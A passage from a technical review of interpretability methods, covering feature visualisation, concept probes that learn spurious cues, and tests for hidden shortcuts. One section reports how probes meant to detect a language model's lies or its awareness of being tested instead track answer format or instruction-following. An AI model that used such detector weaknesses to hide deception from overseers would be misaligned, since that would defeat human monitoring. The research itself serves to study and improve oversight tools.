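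Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the earlier task of choosing between two photographs, testing 767 units from nine networks with more than 1,900 people. People were right about 80% of the time with dataset examples, and synthetic pictures helped less for every network compared. For a ResNet50 trained to resist small malicious changes to its input, synthetic pictures were significantly more useful than for an ordinary ResNet50, but still far less useful than dataset examples. The improvement fits the clearer pictures that Engstrom and colleagues got from networks trained this way.

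These tests were easy because the two photographs came from the extremes of each unit's responses. For two of the networks, the researchers also tried slightly less extreme photographs, drawing the stronger one from around the 99th percentile. Accuracy with synthetic pictures fell close to chance, and accuracy with dataset examples also fell sharply. As with the two fur detectors, a picture of what activates a unit most shows little about its weaker responses.

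Geirhos and colleagues used the data for 84 of the Inception-V1 units to test whether simpler units are easier to understand. They started searches from photographs and measured how sharply each search turned from one step to the next. People did better on units for which the search turned less at the start, with a correlation of −0.36. Their performance showed no such relationship with how far the whole search strayed from a straight line, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary.

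### Features that always occur together

The main weakness of dataset examples is that they can't separate features that nearly always occur together, such as a dog's eyes and its face, and these experiments barely measure that weakness. A synthetic picture can show the eyes alone. Similarly, a search over text found misspellings for the "example" neuron that few people would have tried.

Suppose a unit responds only to eyes, but a participant concludes from dataset examples that it responds to dogs' faces. When asked which of two photographs activates the unit, the participant is usually still right, because the photograph with eyes nearly always shows a face too. The mistake doesn't lower the participant's score as long as the test photographs contain the same correlations as the reference pictures.

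The test with covered squares is stricter, but a 90 by 90 pixel square covers 16% of a 224 by 224 pixel picture, which can be enough to hide both eyes and much of the face at once. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the square's fixed size and shape limit how precisely it can cover the important part.

A better test of the claimed advantage of synthetic pictures would use pictures that separate the features, such as a dog's eyes on a plain background and a dog's face with the eyes hidden. If people who had seen synthetic pictures were better at predicting which of these activates the unit more, the synthetic pictures would have helped them find the feature that causes the response. The existing experiments mainly show that dataset examples are better for predicting responses to ordinary photographs. Someone who wants to know which feature a concept probe relies on needs evidence from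 tests that separate the features.

Dataset examples have no advantage in the theory either. Geirhos and colleagues point out that two functions can have the same ten strongest examples and still behave very differently, even close to those examples. Real photographs pass the layer-by-layer test, but only because they are natural images.

### Starting from a photograph

A search that starts from a photograph and changes it only a little might keep the network's activations closer to natural ones than a search that starts from noise. Researchers tested this in *Feature Accentuation* (2024). Their method starts from a photograph **x**₀ and looks for the picture **x** that maximises

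*f*(**x**) − λ · ‖L(**x**) − L(**x**₀)‖

*f* is the response of the chosen feature, and L gives the activations at one layer, usually an early one. At every step, the program applies the same random crops and noise to both pictures. Measuring the distance from the original in pixels instead produced the familiar faint patterns spread over the whole picture. Measuring it in an early layer concentrated the change on the parts that mattered for the feature.

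They then adapted the test by Geirhos and colleagues, correlating the activations of pairs of pictures and averaging the results over all layers. Pictures built from noise again correlated weakly with photographs of their class. The altered photographs correlated more strongly with other photographs of the class than those photographs did with one another.

Starting from a natural image was not enough to achieve this. With λ at 0, the pictures drifted towards the kind produced by a search from noise. A very large λ kept the activations natural in early layers but gave worse scores in later ones, so a moderate value worked best.

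A synthetic image that exaggerates what is typical of a class can score higher than real photographs. Suppose the activations for each photograph are the sum of a part that the whole class shares and a part unique to the photograph, each with a variance of 1. Two photographs then correlate at 0.5, but an image that produces only the shared part correlates with each of them at 1/√2, or about 0.71.

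A more serious limitation is that much of an altered photograph is still the original. If the search adds a change perpendicular to the original activations and a third of their length, the new activations will have a cosine similarity of 0.95 to the original ones, whatever the change is. The penalty also directly favors similarity at one of the layers. The result is therefore good evidence that the network processes the picture as a whole much like a photograph, but weaker evidence that it processes the added feature like a natural one.

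A researcher could test the added feature by subtracting the original activations from the new ones. If the search has added a car to a street, the result should resemble the difference in activations between natural photographs of the same street with and without a car.

The researchers also tested whether altered photographs help people with difficult cases, in which a photograph activates a feature strongly but the network represents it quite differently from the top dataset examples. Participants chose which of two photographs similar to the difficult one would also activate the feature. They were right 58.4% of the time after seeing the altered photograph, 55.9% after seeing dataset examples, and 50.3% without any explanation. The paper reports a significant advantage for its method (*p* = 0.021), which is hard to reconcile with its standard errors of about 5 points on each average.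 Altered photographs gave the best result in 22 cases, no explanation in 17, and dataset examples in 14.

Altered photographs can mislead readers into thinking that a network found a concept in the original when it did not. When the researchers altered a photograph of an iguana to raise its "school bus" score, the picture changed substantially, although the network had found nothing like a school bus in the original. They therefore show the change only in regions that a separate method identifies as already contributing to the response. This makes sense for explaining why a photograph activates a feature, but it would defeat the purpose of concept backpropagation, where the concept is often absent from the original. The researchers also warn that their penalty may keep the picture too close to the original to reveal a spurious cue.

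VITAL, the method from Görgün and colleagues, searches for images whose activations match those of reference photographs. The layer-by-layer test measures something close to this, so VITAL should do well on it, but a high score would be weak evidence that the network processes these images as it processes natural ones. A fairer test would use layers that the search did not match.

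## How probes come to rely on cues that accompany a concept

A car probe can learn to rely on roads even when every training photograph has the right label, partly because the training examples do little to determine the probe's weights.

### More weights than examples

The ResNet50 layer that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues probed outputs 2,048 numbers at each of 7 × 7 positions, or 100,352 activations. They trained each probe on 100 photographs. Requiring a score of 1 for the 50 photographs with cars and −1 for the 50 without gives 100 equations with 100,353 unknowns (the weights and the offset). Unless the activations of some photographs are exact combinations of the others', these equations have solutions for any labels, even random ones. The solutions form a space of 100,253 dimensions, so a wide range of directions separates the training set perfectly.

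When several directions separate the examples, the one a probe learns depends on the training method. Once a probe separates the examples, doubling its weights makes it more confident and lowers its loss. Without a penalty on their size, the weights therefore keep growing, and only their direction is worth interpreting. With plain gradient descent, this direction approaches the one that leaves the widest gap between the two sets of examples. Adam, another common method, arrives at a noticeably different direction.

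Training a probe to find the widest gap between two sets of examples favours spurious cues. Suppose one activation responds to hulls and another to water, and their values are (1, 2) for every photograph of a boat and (0, 0) for all the others. The gap is 1 if the probe uses only the hull and 2 if it uses only the water, and it is widest, at √5 or about 2.24, along the direction (1, 2). The probe therefore gives water twice as much weight as the hull, because water differs more between the two sets.

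If there were only two activations, one photograph of an empty sea, at (0, 2), would correct this, because the widest gap would then lie along (1, 0), which ignores water. But with 100,352 activations, that photograph will also have peculiarities. Suppose a third activation is 5 for the empty sea and 0 for all the other photographs. The widest gap now lies along (1, 1.72, −0.69), so the probe still relies mostly on water and uses the third activation to make an exception for the empty sea. The probe would need many different empty seas before ignoring the water worked better than making exceptions.

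A cue can also be easier to detect than the concept. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, trained probes on a network that recognises melanoma, a skin cancer. Probes for incidental features, such as dark corners and rulers, were right 80% to 90% of the time, while the best probes for medical features, such as irregular streaks, were right only 60% to 75%. If doctors placed rulers mainly next to irregular lesions, a probe for irregularity could do well by detecting rulers.

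### A probe that never saw the concept

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues test how well a probe can detect a concept when trained only on photographs without it. They start with an ordinary probe, say for horses, run it on other photographs without horses, and collect 50 that it mistakes for horse photographs. They label these false positives "horse" and train a second probe to distinguish them from the 50 horseless photographs used to train the first. Then they test both probes on the same new photographs, half of which show horses.

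Averaged over 148 kinds of object, the second probe was right 74% of the time, compared with 81% for the first. Features that occur without the object are therefore enough to predict it fairly well.

But we can't conclude that the first probe gets most of its accuracy from such features. Wheels alone might give 75% accuracy and roads alone 74%, and we couldn't tell from the second probe's success which of them the first probe uses.

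Some of these features are part of the concept rather than things that accompany it. In the paper's examples, the false positives for "building" suggest that the probe responds to sky, and those for "car" show roads and buildings, but those for "dog" seem to share features of living animals. A probe that responds to fur and legs has learned something about dogs, though not how to distinguish them from cats, and this is a different fault from responding to the lawn.

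Some false positives may contain the object because the labels missed it. Suppose 2% of the photographs labeled negative contain the object, and the first probe accepts 81% of those and 19% of the rest. About 8% of the accepted photographs would then contain the object, or four of the 50. Someone could check the false positives by hand, divide them into those that share parts with the object and those that share only its surroundings, and train a probe on each group. The accuracy of the probe trained on the second group would better measure how well a probe can do with spurious cues alone.

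Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also compared the two concept vectors and found an average cosine similarity of 0.62. The vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which often occur together, reached only 0.44. The researchers take this as a sign that much of the ordinary probe's predictive power comes from spurious correlations.

Both probes used the same 50 negative photographs, which makes the comparison less informative. Let **a**, **b** and **c** be the average activations of the horses, the false positives and the shared negatives. If the vectors were differences of averages, they would be **a** − **c** and **b** − **c**. Even if the three averages differed only by independent noise of equal size, the shared **c** would give a cosine of about 0.5. Real activations aren't pure noise, so we can't subtract this from 0.62, but "sink" and "toilet" probably had separate negatives, so their cosine wouldn't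 have been raised in this way.

Nicolson and colleagues saw a similar effect in the skin pictures. When they used photographs labelled "absent" as negatives, the vector for regular blood vessel patterns was most similar to the vector for the opposite concept, irregular patterns. They suspect the shared negatives caused this, since the effect disappeared when they used random negatives.

Selecting the false positives also adds to the similarity. They are photographs that score highly on the first vector, so a second vector trained on them will lean towards the first whatever the photographs show. Repeating the procedure with fresh negatives, and with a first probe trained on random labels, would show how much of the 0.62 similarity remains to be explained.

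### Replacing the background

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues ran a more direct test, keeping the object in each test photograph but replacing the background with a random picture that did not contain the concept. Over five repetitions, the ordinary probes' average accuracy fell from 0.829 to 0.551. Since guessing gives 0.5, they lost about 84% of their advantage over guessing.

We would expect this if probes rely on backgrounds, but pasted pictures are also unnatural. They have cut edges, mismatched lighting and objects in unlikely places, such as cars in kitchens, and some objects cover only about 1% of the frame. The network itself may fail to recognise an object in such a picture, and then no probe could find it.

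The probe's threshold could also be the problem. Suppose photographs with cars normally score 3 and those without score −3, with the threshold at zero, and that pasting lowers every score by 4. All the pictures now score below the threshold and accuracy drops to 50%, although those with cars still score higher than those without. Reporting how often a picture with the object outscores one without it would show whether this had happened.

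The accuracy of probes trained with outlines of the object fell only from 0.633 to 0.590, which helps narrow down the explanations. If pasting had destroyed all the information about the objects, these probes would have dropped to 0.5 too, so the layer must still contain some information that the ordinary probes failed to use. But the probes trained with outlines were less accurate to begin with, and 0.590 is still low, so the results don't show that the layer represents objects well apart from their surroundings.

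Another of the paper's measurements compares different unnatural changes. For a concept vector **v** of length 1 and a change **Δz** in the activations, it is

*R* = 1 − average of |**v** · **Δz**| / ‖**Δz‖**

A value of 1 means that the change doesn't affect the probe's score. The values for the ordinary probes were 0.978 for added noise, 0.982 for removing colour and 0.938 for new backgrounds. In a space with so many dimensions, a randomly chosen direction would get about 0.997, so these values are less close to perfect than they look. Relative to the size of the change in activations, new backgrounds moved the ordinary probes' scores almost three times as much as noise did. For the probes trained with outlines, backgrounds (0.990) had no more effect than noise (0.986). Since noise is unnatural too, this suggests that the ordinary probes depend on backgrounds, though noise is an imperfect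 control because it has no cut edges.

### Other ways to compute the vector

The simplest alternative is the difference of averages, which Pahde and colleagues call a Pattern-CAV.

Training with outlines works differently. At each of the 49 positions, the program multiplies the 2,048 activations by their weights and adds them up, which gives a map

φ(*h*, *w*) = Σ *v*(*c*, *h*, *w*) · *z*(*c*, *h*, *w*), summed over *c*

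where *h* and *w* give the position and *c* runs over the 2,048 activations there. It passes each value through a sigmoid and adjusts the weights until the map matches the object's outline. A probe trained in this way learns where the object is, which partly explains why it is worse at deciding whether the photograph contains one. The researchers also tried the average of this vector and the ordinary one.

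Pooling sums each of the 2,048 activations over all positions before they reach the probe, so a wheel counts equally wherever it appears. This cuts the probe's weights from 100,352 to 2,048, still far more than the number of training photographs.

In the table, the last column gives the share of all positive contributions to the score that come from positions inside the object's outline.

| Concept vector | Accuracy | Accuracy with new backgrounds | Share from the object |
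|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | 0.829 | 0.551 | 0.161 |
| Difference of averages | 0.804 | 0.535 | 0.143 |
| Trained with outlines | 0.633 | 0.590 | 0.231 |
| Average of ordinary and outline vectors | 0.831 | 0.571 | 0.193 |
| Ordinary probe, pooled | 0.848 | 0.571 | 0.186 |
| Difference of averages, pooled | 0.823 | 0.539 | 0.155 |
| Trained with outlines, pooled | 0.728 | 0.607 | 0.225 |
| Average of both, pooled | 0.848 | 0.586 | 0.205 |

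Pooling improves nearly every figure without lowering accuracy, so there is little reason not to use it for objects that can appear anywhere. The outlines help more than pooling with new backgrounds, but they lower ordinary accuracy and someone has to draw them. No method gets far above guessing once the background changes. The last column is harder to judge because an activation in a late layer responds to a large part of the picture, so one on the road may be responding to the car.

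The difference of averages does worst with new backgrounds, although Pahde and colleagues found that it represents concepts more accurately than a classifier's weights. They made pairs of pictures with and without a concept, such as a timestamp or a bird's wing, and treated the difference in activations within each pair as the concept's true direction. The difference of averages was closer to that direction in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 and on three datasets, though the classifier separated the examples better.

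The two results are compatible because averaging helps with unrelated variation, the problem of filters and patterns, but not with spurious cues. In the bird pictures, every part except the one that defined the class was random, so averaging cancelled the others. It can't cancel a road that appears in nearly every photograph of a car. In the example with the boats, one empty sea among 50 negatives changes the difference of averages only from (1, 2) to (1, 1.96).

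This also explains a result from Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues. When they increased the training set from 10 to 250 photographs of each kind, ordinary probes and those trained with outlines kept improving, but the difference of averages did not, because a few counterexamples barely change an average.

A researcher may sometimes want a vector that includes everything correlated with the concept. Pahde and colleagues used concept vectors to retrain networks to ignore an unwanted cue. A VGG16 network had learned to treat an inserted timestamp as a sign of melanoma, and it classified only 28% of skin pictures correctly when all of them had the timestamp. Retraining with vectors from various classifiers raised this to between 30% and 37%, while retraining with the difference of averages raised it to 69%. For ResNet50, the difference of averages had only a small advantage (71% compared with at most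 69%).

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also suggest subtracting from the ordinary vector the part that points along the false-positive vector. With both vectors at length 1, the result is

**v** − (**v** · **v**ᶠᵖ) **v**ᶠᵖ

This would remove roads from the car vector, but it might also remove fur from the dog vector. The researchers acknowledge that the method only makes sense if it works better than adding the false positives to the negative training examples, but they did not test whether it does.

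### Other concepts, other layers, other positions

Nicolson and colleagues used synthetic pictures of coloured and textured shapes to study how concept vectors pick up other concepts. They call a vector entangled if it also gives higher scores to another concept, whether because of the network or the probe's training pictures. When every combination of colour and shape was equally common in the network's training data, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive similarity. When only triangles could be red, a small similarity appeared. When red and triangles always occurred together, the two vectors were almost as similar as two vectors trained for the same concept. The "red" vector also pointed away from "blue" and "green", so it partly meant "not blue".

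In the version where only triangles could be red, a push along the "red" vector tended to raise the network's score for "striped triangle". The researchers consider this misleading, because the network recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set and so probably didn't use colour. But the test set would have contained no red squares, so a network that treated red as extra evidence for a triangle could also have made no mistakes. Testing the network on striped red squares would show whether it used colour this way.

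The choice of layer can matter just as much. "Striped" probes were more than 96% accurate in every layer of ResNet50 tested. In a late layer, pushing activations along the vector tended to raise the scores for tigers and leopards, but in earlier layers it had no such effect. The researchers prove that two vectors in different layers can have the same effect on every input only if the calculation between the layers is linear, apart from a part that repeats with each step along the first vector, which is unlikely in a real network. A picture built for "striped" in one layer therefore can't represent the concept in another. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also warn against choosing a layer by probe accuracy, since later layers may have more accurate probes but worse concept vectors.

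A probe can also come to rely on where a concept appears in the training pictures. When Nicolson and colleagues trained probes on pictures with stripes only on the right, the probes' weights were concentrated on the right. In the skin pictures, the vector for dark borders relied mainly on the top edge. Flipping the training pictures at random made the probe more accurate, but its weights remained uneven.

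### Control tasks for text

A probe on a language model can also memorise words as a shortcut. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a part-of-speech probe that learns to label every "walk" as a verb, regardless of the word's role in the sentence.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a test for this. The researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "walk" might always count as an adjective, and trains a second probe of the same kind to predict these labels. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. A probe that scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels has a selectivity of only 5 points, so much of its accuracy could come from memorisation. A probe that scores 96% and 70% has a selectivity of 26 points.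 Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

The test has critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real language but has only one label in a control task, which makes memorising words the best strategy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when a random model replaced the trained language model, so control accuracy must depend on the model's representations as well as on the probe's ability to memorise.

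More importantly for concept vectors, a control task doesn't detect spurious cues. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. But a car probe that relied entirely on roads could be right 80% of the time on cars and 50% on new photographs with random labels, which roads don't predict, giving it a respectable selectivity of 30 points. Random labels show whether a probe can succeed without any real pattern, but the association between roads and cars is a real pattern. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues refer to Belinkov's 2022 review *Probing Classifiers* for a discussion of how spurious correlations affect language probes in general.

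### Benchmarks, lies and harmful requests

Some researchers train probes to detect whether a language model is being tested, usually by comparing questions from benchmarks (standard test sets) with ordinary user requests. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, suspected that such probes recognise the layout of a benchmark question. She trained one on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using benchmark questions and user requests of matched length. It classified 98.8% of the benchmark questions as tests and none of the user requests. But when another model had rewritten user requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. Rewriting requests in an academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe was relying on layout rather than formal style.

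Devbunova then trained a probe on all four combinations of purpose and layout. The error on rewritten requests fell to 7.2%, and the probe recognised all the conversational test prompts. Breaking the correlation in the training data removed the reliance on layout, but may have introduced another cue. The conversational test prompts all came from one dataset of dialogues, and the prompts used to check the new probe came from the same sources as its training prompts, so it could have learned to recognise the sources. It also classified all 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as ordinary use, although they are meant for testing models.

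*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) instead uses 16 pairs of prompts that match in style, length and topic, and differ only in whether the wording suggests a test. This excludes layout as a cue, but some of the test prompts mention a benchmark or test, so the probe may respond to those words.

Probes for lies are an even clearer example. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes, one in two versions, on Llama 3.3 70B. They suspected that the probes had learned to detect whether an answer follows instructions, because a model trained to be honest usually disobeys when it lies. In one test, the model is told to add 7 and 6 and put the result in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting instruction, while the false answer, "[11]", follows it.

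The researchers measured how often a probe ranks a true answer above a false one, where chance is 0.5. Eight of the nine versions scored between 0.03 and 0.39. The ninth scored 0.956, but only because it tends to rank answers the wrong way round. These scores are stronger evidence than the fall to 0.551 with new backgrounds. Strange inputs can bring a probe's score down to about 0.5, but a score near 0 means that the probe consistently follows something opposed to the truth. The equivalent for images would be to test a car probe on cars in showrooms and on empty motorways.

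The probe with by far the largest training set, 129,776 responses, had the lowest score, 0.032. More data helps only if the new examples separate the concept from the cue. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore added examples in which the model has instructions to answer falsely, so that answering truthfully means disobeying. Their new probe scored 1.000 on this test, which they point out is unsurprising because they designed the training data for it. Its score of 0.976 on a separate test is more informative. In that test, the model plays characters such as a flat-earther, and the probe has to rank true answers above the character's false ones.

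Not every probe depends on such simple cues. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to detect which capabilities a request requires and tested them on 220 requests with misleading wording. On three kinds of label, the probes scored 12 to 23 percentage points higher than a classifier given only the words. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports a similar advantage for probes that detect harmful requests, but much of it disappeared on an independent set of prompts. There, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful.

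A probe can also pass every test for known cues and still rely on an unknown one. On Gemma 4 31B, one of the older lie detectors scored almost perfectly on all three tests that von Klinski and colleagues designed for particular cues, including the one for following instructions. But it scored only 0.171 at ranking true answers above those of the flat-earther and the other characters.

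## How well visualisation exposes a probe's spurious cues

Von Klinski and colleagues designed each of their tests of lie detectors around a cue they already suspected. Visualisation would be most useful if it could reveal cues that nobody had thought to test for.

### Roads, water and grass

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also built images for other ordinary probes. Just as the "car" image showed road and vegetation, the "boat" image showed water and the "horse" image showed grass or hay. With probes trained on outlines, the cars had less road, the boats less water and the horses less grass or hay.

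These differences must come from the probes, but the images could contain less water and road because other textures take up the space, rather than because the probes rely less on those cues. Outline-trained probes favour textures that fill the object, such as shiny metal for cars, which leaves less room for road in the image.

An image built for the second kind of car probe, which was trained on false positives and never shown a car, contained similar road and vegetation. Removing this probe's direction from the ordinary car vector made the road and vegetation much fainter.

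This suggests that the two probes share these cues, but the subtraction also changes the vector substantially. At the average cosine similarity of 0.62, the new vector points about 38 degrees away from the old one, and a change that large might weaken many details. A control would subtract an equally large component along a direction that mixes the car vector with a random one. If the road stayed in that image, it would have to have faded in the original experiment because of the false-positive direction in particular.

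Sorted photographs gave an overview of what each vector responded to, but were less useful for finding cues.

### A cue in the corner

Probes for "building" often relied on the upper corners of the photograph. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suspect that the probes were detecting sky, as a sign that the photograph was taken outdoors. They found this cue with concept localisation maps, which show how much each position in a photograph adds to the probe's score, and they report that other visualisation methods did not easily reveal it.

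To compute a map, the program takes the same sums as in training with outlines, one for each of the 7 × 7 positions, and adds an equal share of the offset *b* to each:

φ\*(*h*, *w*) = *b*/49 + Σ *v*(*c*, *h*, *w*) · *z*(*c*, *h*, *w*), summed over *c*

The 49 values add up to the probe's score before the sigmoid. Suppose a smaller grid has four positions, with sums of 3 and 0.5 in the top row and 1.5 and 2 in the bottom row, and the offset is −4. The offset is split equally, so each position receives −1. The map then has 2 and −0.5 at the top and 0.5 and 1 at the bottom, which add up to the score of 3. Without the offset, all four values would be positive and the map would be harder to read. The program then enlarges the map to the size of the photograph, blurs it, hides the negative values and lays the rest over the photograph.

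For cars, the maps matched the synthetic images. Ordinary probes relied on the lower parts of the car, including the wheels, and on the road beneath, while outline-trained probes relied on areas spread more evenly over the car.

For buildings, the search may have hidden the cue, because its random transformations discourage any pattern that works in only one place. The results for pooled probes, which give a feature the same weight at every position, fit this explanation. Their maps showed much less reliance on the corners, yet the synthetic images for pooled and unpooled ordinary probes generally looked similar, so a researcher who had only the images could easily have missed the difference.

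The sky explanation is still uncertain. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues point out that a sky detector should highlight the whole sky, not just one corner. They suspect the network gets the position of the image's edges from the border of filler values that its layers add around their input.

A bright corner might also be harmless. Suppose the corner adds 2 to the score of every photograph, indoors and outdoors, and the offset is 2 lower to compensate. The corner would stand out in every map but would not help the probe recognise buildings. The paper mentions an alternative map that subtracts the average activation at each position, which would remove this constant contribution but requires a set of reference photographs. Comparing the corner's average contribution in photographs with and without buildings would also help. If the averages differ, pasting sky into the corner of an indoor photograph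 would test whether sky causes the difference.

### Planted cues

Nobody has a complete list of the cues the building probe uses, so we can't tell how many the maps missed. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a cue themselves. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class. For example, every hand X-ray of a child before puberty might carry the tag.

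To check that a network had learned the cue, they added it to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as relying on the cue if more than 85% of these pictures switched to the chosen class. In the networks they used as clean controls, fewer than 10% switched for any cue and class.

The study tested three types of explanation. Attribution maps mark the pixels that matter most for an answer. Kim and colleagues' concept-vector test measures whether moving the network's activations along a concept's vector raises a class score. The third type ranks the training pictures by their influence on an answer.

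When the researchers knew the cue and looked for it, they could find the tag and the stripes with the first two types. For hand X-rays with the tag, the attribution maps had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method, to an ideal map that marked only the tag (1 means identical). For the blurred background, the similarity was only 0.13 to 0.21. The concept test also missed the blur, even with a vector trained for it. The training pictures ranked highest for a picture with a cue tended to contain the same cue, but a user would have to choose such a picture and notice the shared cue.

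To imitate a user who doesn't know the cue, the researchers generated explanations only for pictures without it, then compared the results for networks that relied on the cue with those for clean networks. With concept vectors for parts of the hand, such as the wrist, the scores did not differ significantly. For three of the four attribution methods, the maps for hand X-rays did differ, with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by the paper's own rule of thumb. But a user with only one network has nothing to compare its maps with, and two clean networks might differ just as much.

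The attribution maps also gave false alarms. When a clean network received a hand X-ray with a tag, the similarity between its maps and the ideal map, which marked only the tag, was still 0.46 to 0.61. A tag that is bright in an attribution map is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on the tag. Concept localisation maps differ in that they divide up a linear score exactly, but they would still be worth comparing with maps for unrelated probes.

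Automatic methods for finding concepts may still miss unknown cues. One of them, ACE, cuts pictures into segments and tests each kind of segment as a concept. Adebayo and colleagues found that the segmentation isolated the tag in only a quarter of the pictures they tried, and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

The researchers then asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a network that classifies dog breeds, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. They warned one group about possible spurious cues and did not warn the other. The table gives the median ratings:

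| Explanation shown | Clean network, no warning | Clean network, warning | Network with cue, no warning | Network with cue, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who were warned and saw concept scores rejected the network with the cue. Without a warning, people who saw any of the explanations gave it a 3, and those who saw none gave it a 4. The explanations seem to have made people a little more doubtful.

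*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more favourably, that some of these explanations may work for unknown cues. It introduces a way to compare all types of explanation on this task.

Adebayo and colleagues did not test images built by a search, so their result doesn't directly apply to such images. An attribution map can't mark a tag that isn't in the picture, but a search that starts from noise could produce a tag even if the user had never seen a picture with one. The user would still have to recognise the tag and realise that it doesn't belong. A blurred background would be even harder to spot, because an image built from noise may have no clear background, and some priors rule out blur altogether.

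Their cues were also in the network's training data, whereas a probe can pick up a cue from its own examples. To test this case directly, a researcher could leave the network unchanged, paste a small tag onto the 50 photographs of cars used to train the probe, and build an image for the probe. Viewers who didn't know about the tag would then describe what they saw. The test would be fair only if the probe had learned the tag, which the researcher could check by adding the tag to photographs without cars.

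### Searching for outlying units

Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022), in *DORA*, used synthetic images to look for unknown cues. Their method builds several images for every unit in a layer and shows them to the whole layer. This gives each unit a list of how strongly all the units respond to its images. The distance between two units depends on the angle θ between their lists:

*d* = √((1 − cos θ) / 2)

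The distance is 0 if the lists point the same way and about 0.71 if they are perpendicular. A standard outlier-detection program then picks out units far from the others, on the assumption that a unit for watermarks will be unlike those for animals and objects.

As a test, the researchers trained a network to recognise 200 classes of ordinary photographs and ten handwritten digits, then used outlier-detection programs to look for the ten digit units. Averaged over five programs, a digit unit ranked as more unusual than a photograph unit 76% of the time when the distance used the whole layer's responses, and 89% when it used only those of the two units being compared. Most real cues would be harder to find, because white digits on black look very different from photographs.

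The method also found cues that nobody had planted. In ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, the images for one outlying unit contained patterns like Chinese characters. When the researchers inserted random Chinese characters into ordinary photographs, the unit responded more strongly to a photograph with characters than to one without them 94% of the time. The unit's nearest neighbours also responded to the characters. ImageNet has no class for watermarks, but earlier research had linked them to its "carton" class.

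In another network, DenseNet121, a unit for Latin letters ranked photographs correctly 84% of the time. After the researchers retrained the whole network on chest X-rays, the figure was still 81%. They found this unit only after widening the search from the most unusual 1% of units to the top 3.5%.

Not every outlier is a problem. In a version of CLIP, the most unusual unit responded to white backgrounds, but several other outliers seemed to detect rare, natural concepts. The method can also miss a cue that affects many units, because those units wouldn't be outliers. Still, the watermark experiments show that synthetic images can suggest an unexpected cue, which researchers can then confirm in natural photographs.

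Something similar might work for probes, though this is untested. A researcher with probes for many concepts could run them all on the image built for "car". A high score from the "road" probe would suggest that the image contains road, without relying on a person's judgement. But the road probe might have learned to use cars as a cue, so a high score would justify further investigation without proving that road is present.

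### Knowing the answer in advance

Bykov and colleagues had no label for what the watermark unit was supposed to detect, whereas a probe is named for a concept from the start. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues warn that such a name invites confirmation bias, the tendency to see what one expects. They note that researchers usually scrutinise directions found without labels, because they have to work out what these mean, but rarely question a vector trained for a named concept.

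Someone who has read "car" may take two dark circles for wheels and overlook the grey area below them. A reader who expects a spurious cue, on the other hand, may see road in any grey texture. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues judged the amounts of road, water and grass by eye, so their comparison would be more convincing if people who didn't know which probe produced each image reached the same conclusion.

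A researcher could use blind labelling to look for spurious cues. They would mix unlabelled images for several probes with images for control probes trained on random labels. Viewers would first describe everything they see in their own words, then choose from a list of possible concepts. The list comes second because it could tell them what to look for. If most viewers write "road" for the car probe's image and few write "car", the researcher has a cue to test. If viewers also find cars in the control images, the cars may come from the network or the search.

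The comparison of ordinary and outline-trained probes is even easier to blind. For each of 20 concepts, a viewer sees one image from each probe, in random order, and chooses the one with more background. A viewer who guessed would choose the ordinary probe's image for 15 or more concepts only about 2% of the time.

Blind labelling can't reveal a cue that the images don't show, such as the one in the corner, so viewers should also describe unlabelled localisation maps.

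### A sequence of checks

The following checks start with the image and end with natural inputs. Researchers have tried parts of this sequence, but the full sequence is a proposal.

1. Repeat the search from several random starts, ideally with another prior as well. Bykov and colleagues used three to five starts per unit, though they found that running each search for longer improved their distances more than adding starts did. This check can expose accidents of the search, but it can't tell whether a detail that recurs belongs to the concept or to a cue.

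2. Repeat the search with probes trained on shuffled labels. Researchers have tested this control for probe accuracy, but its use for images is reasoning. If vegetation also appears in these images, the "car" labels did not cause it. Several shuffles are necessary, because if 40 of the 100 training photographs show roads, a random split could easily put 23 in one half and 17 in the other. Road that disappears after shuffling could still be a spurious cue, since shuffling breaks the link between the label and both cars and roads.

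3. Add the suspected cue to natural inputs that lack the concept. Bykov and colleagues tested this for single units with watermarks, and Adebayo and colleagues for class scores with planted cues. For a concept probe, the procedure would be the same.

4. Remove the cue from natural inputs that have the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested a broad version by replacing the whole background. Removing only a cue that an image has suggested is an untested refinement.

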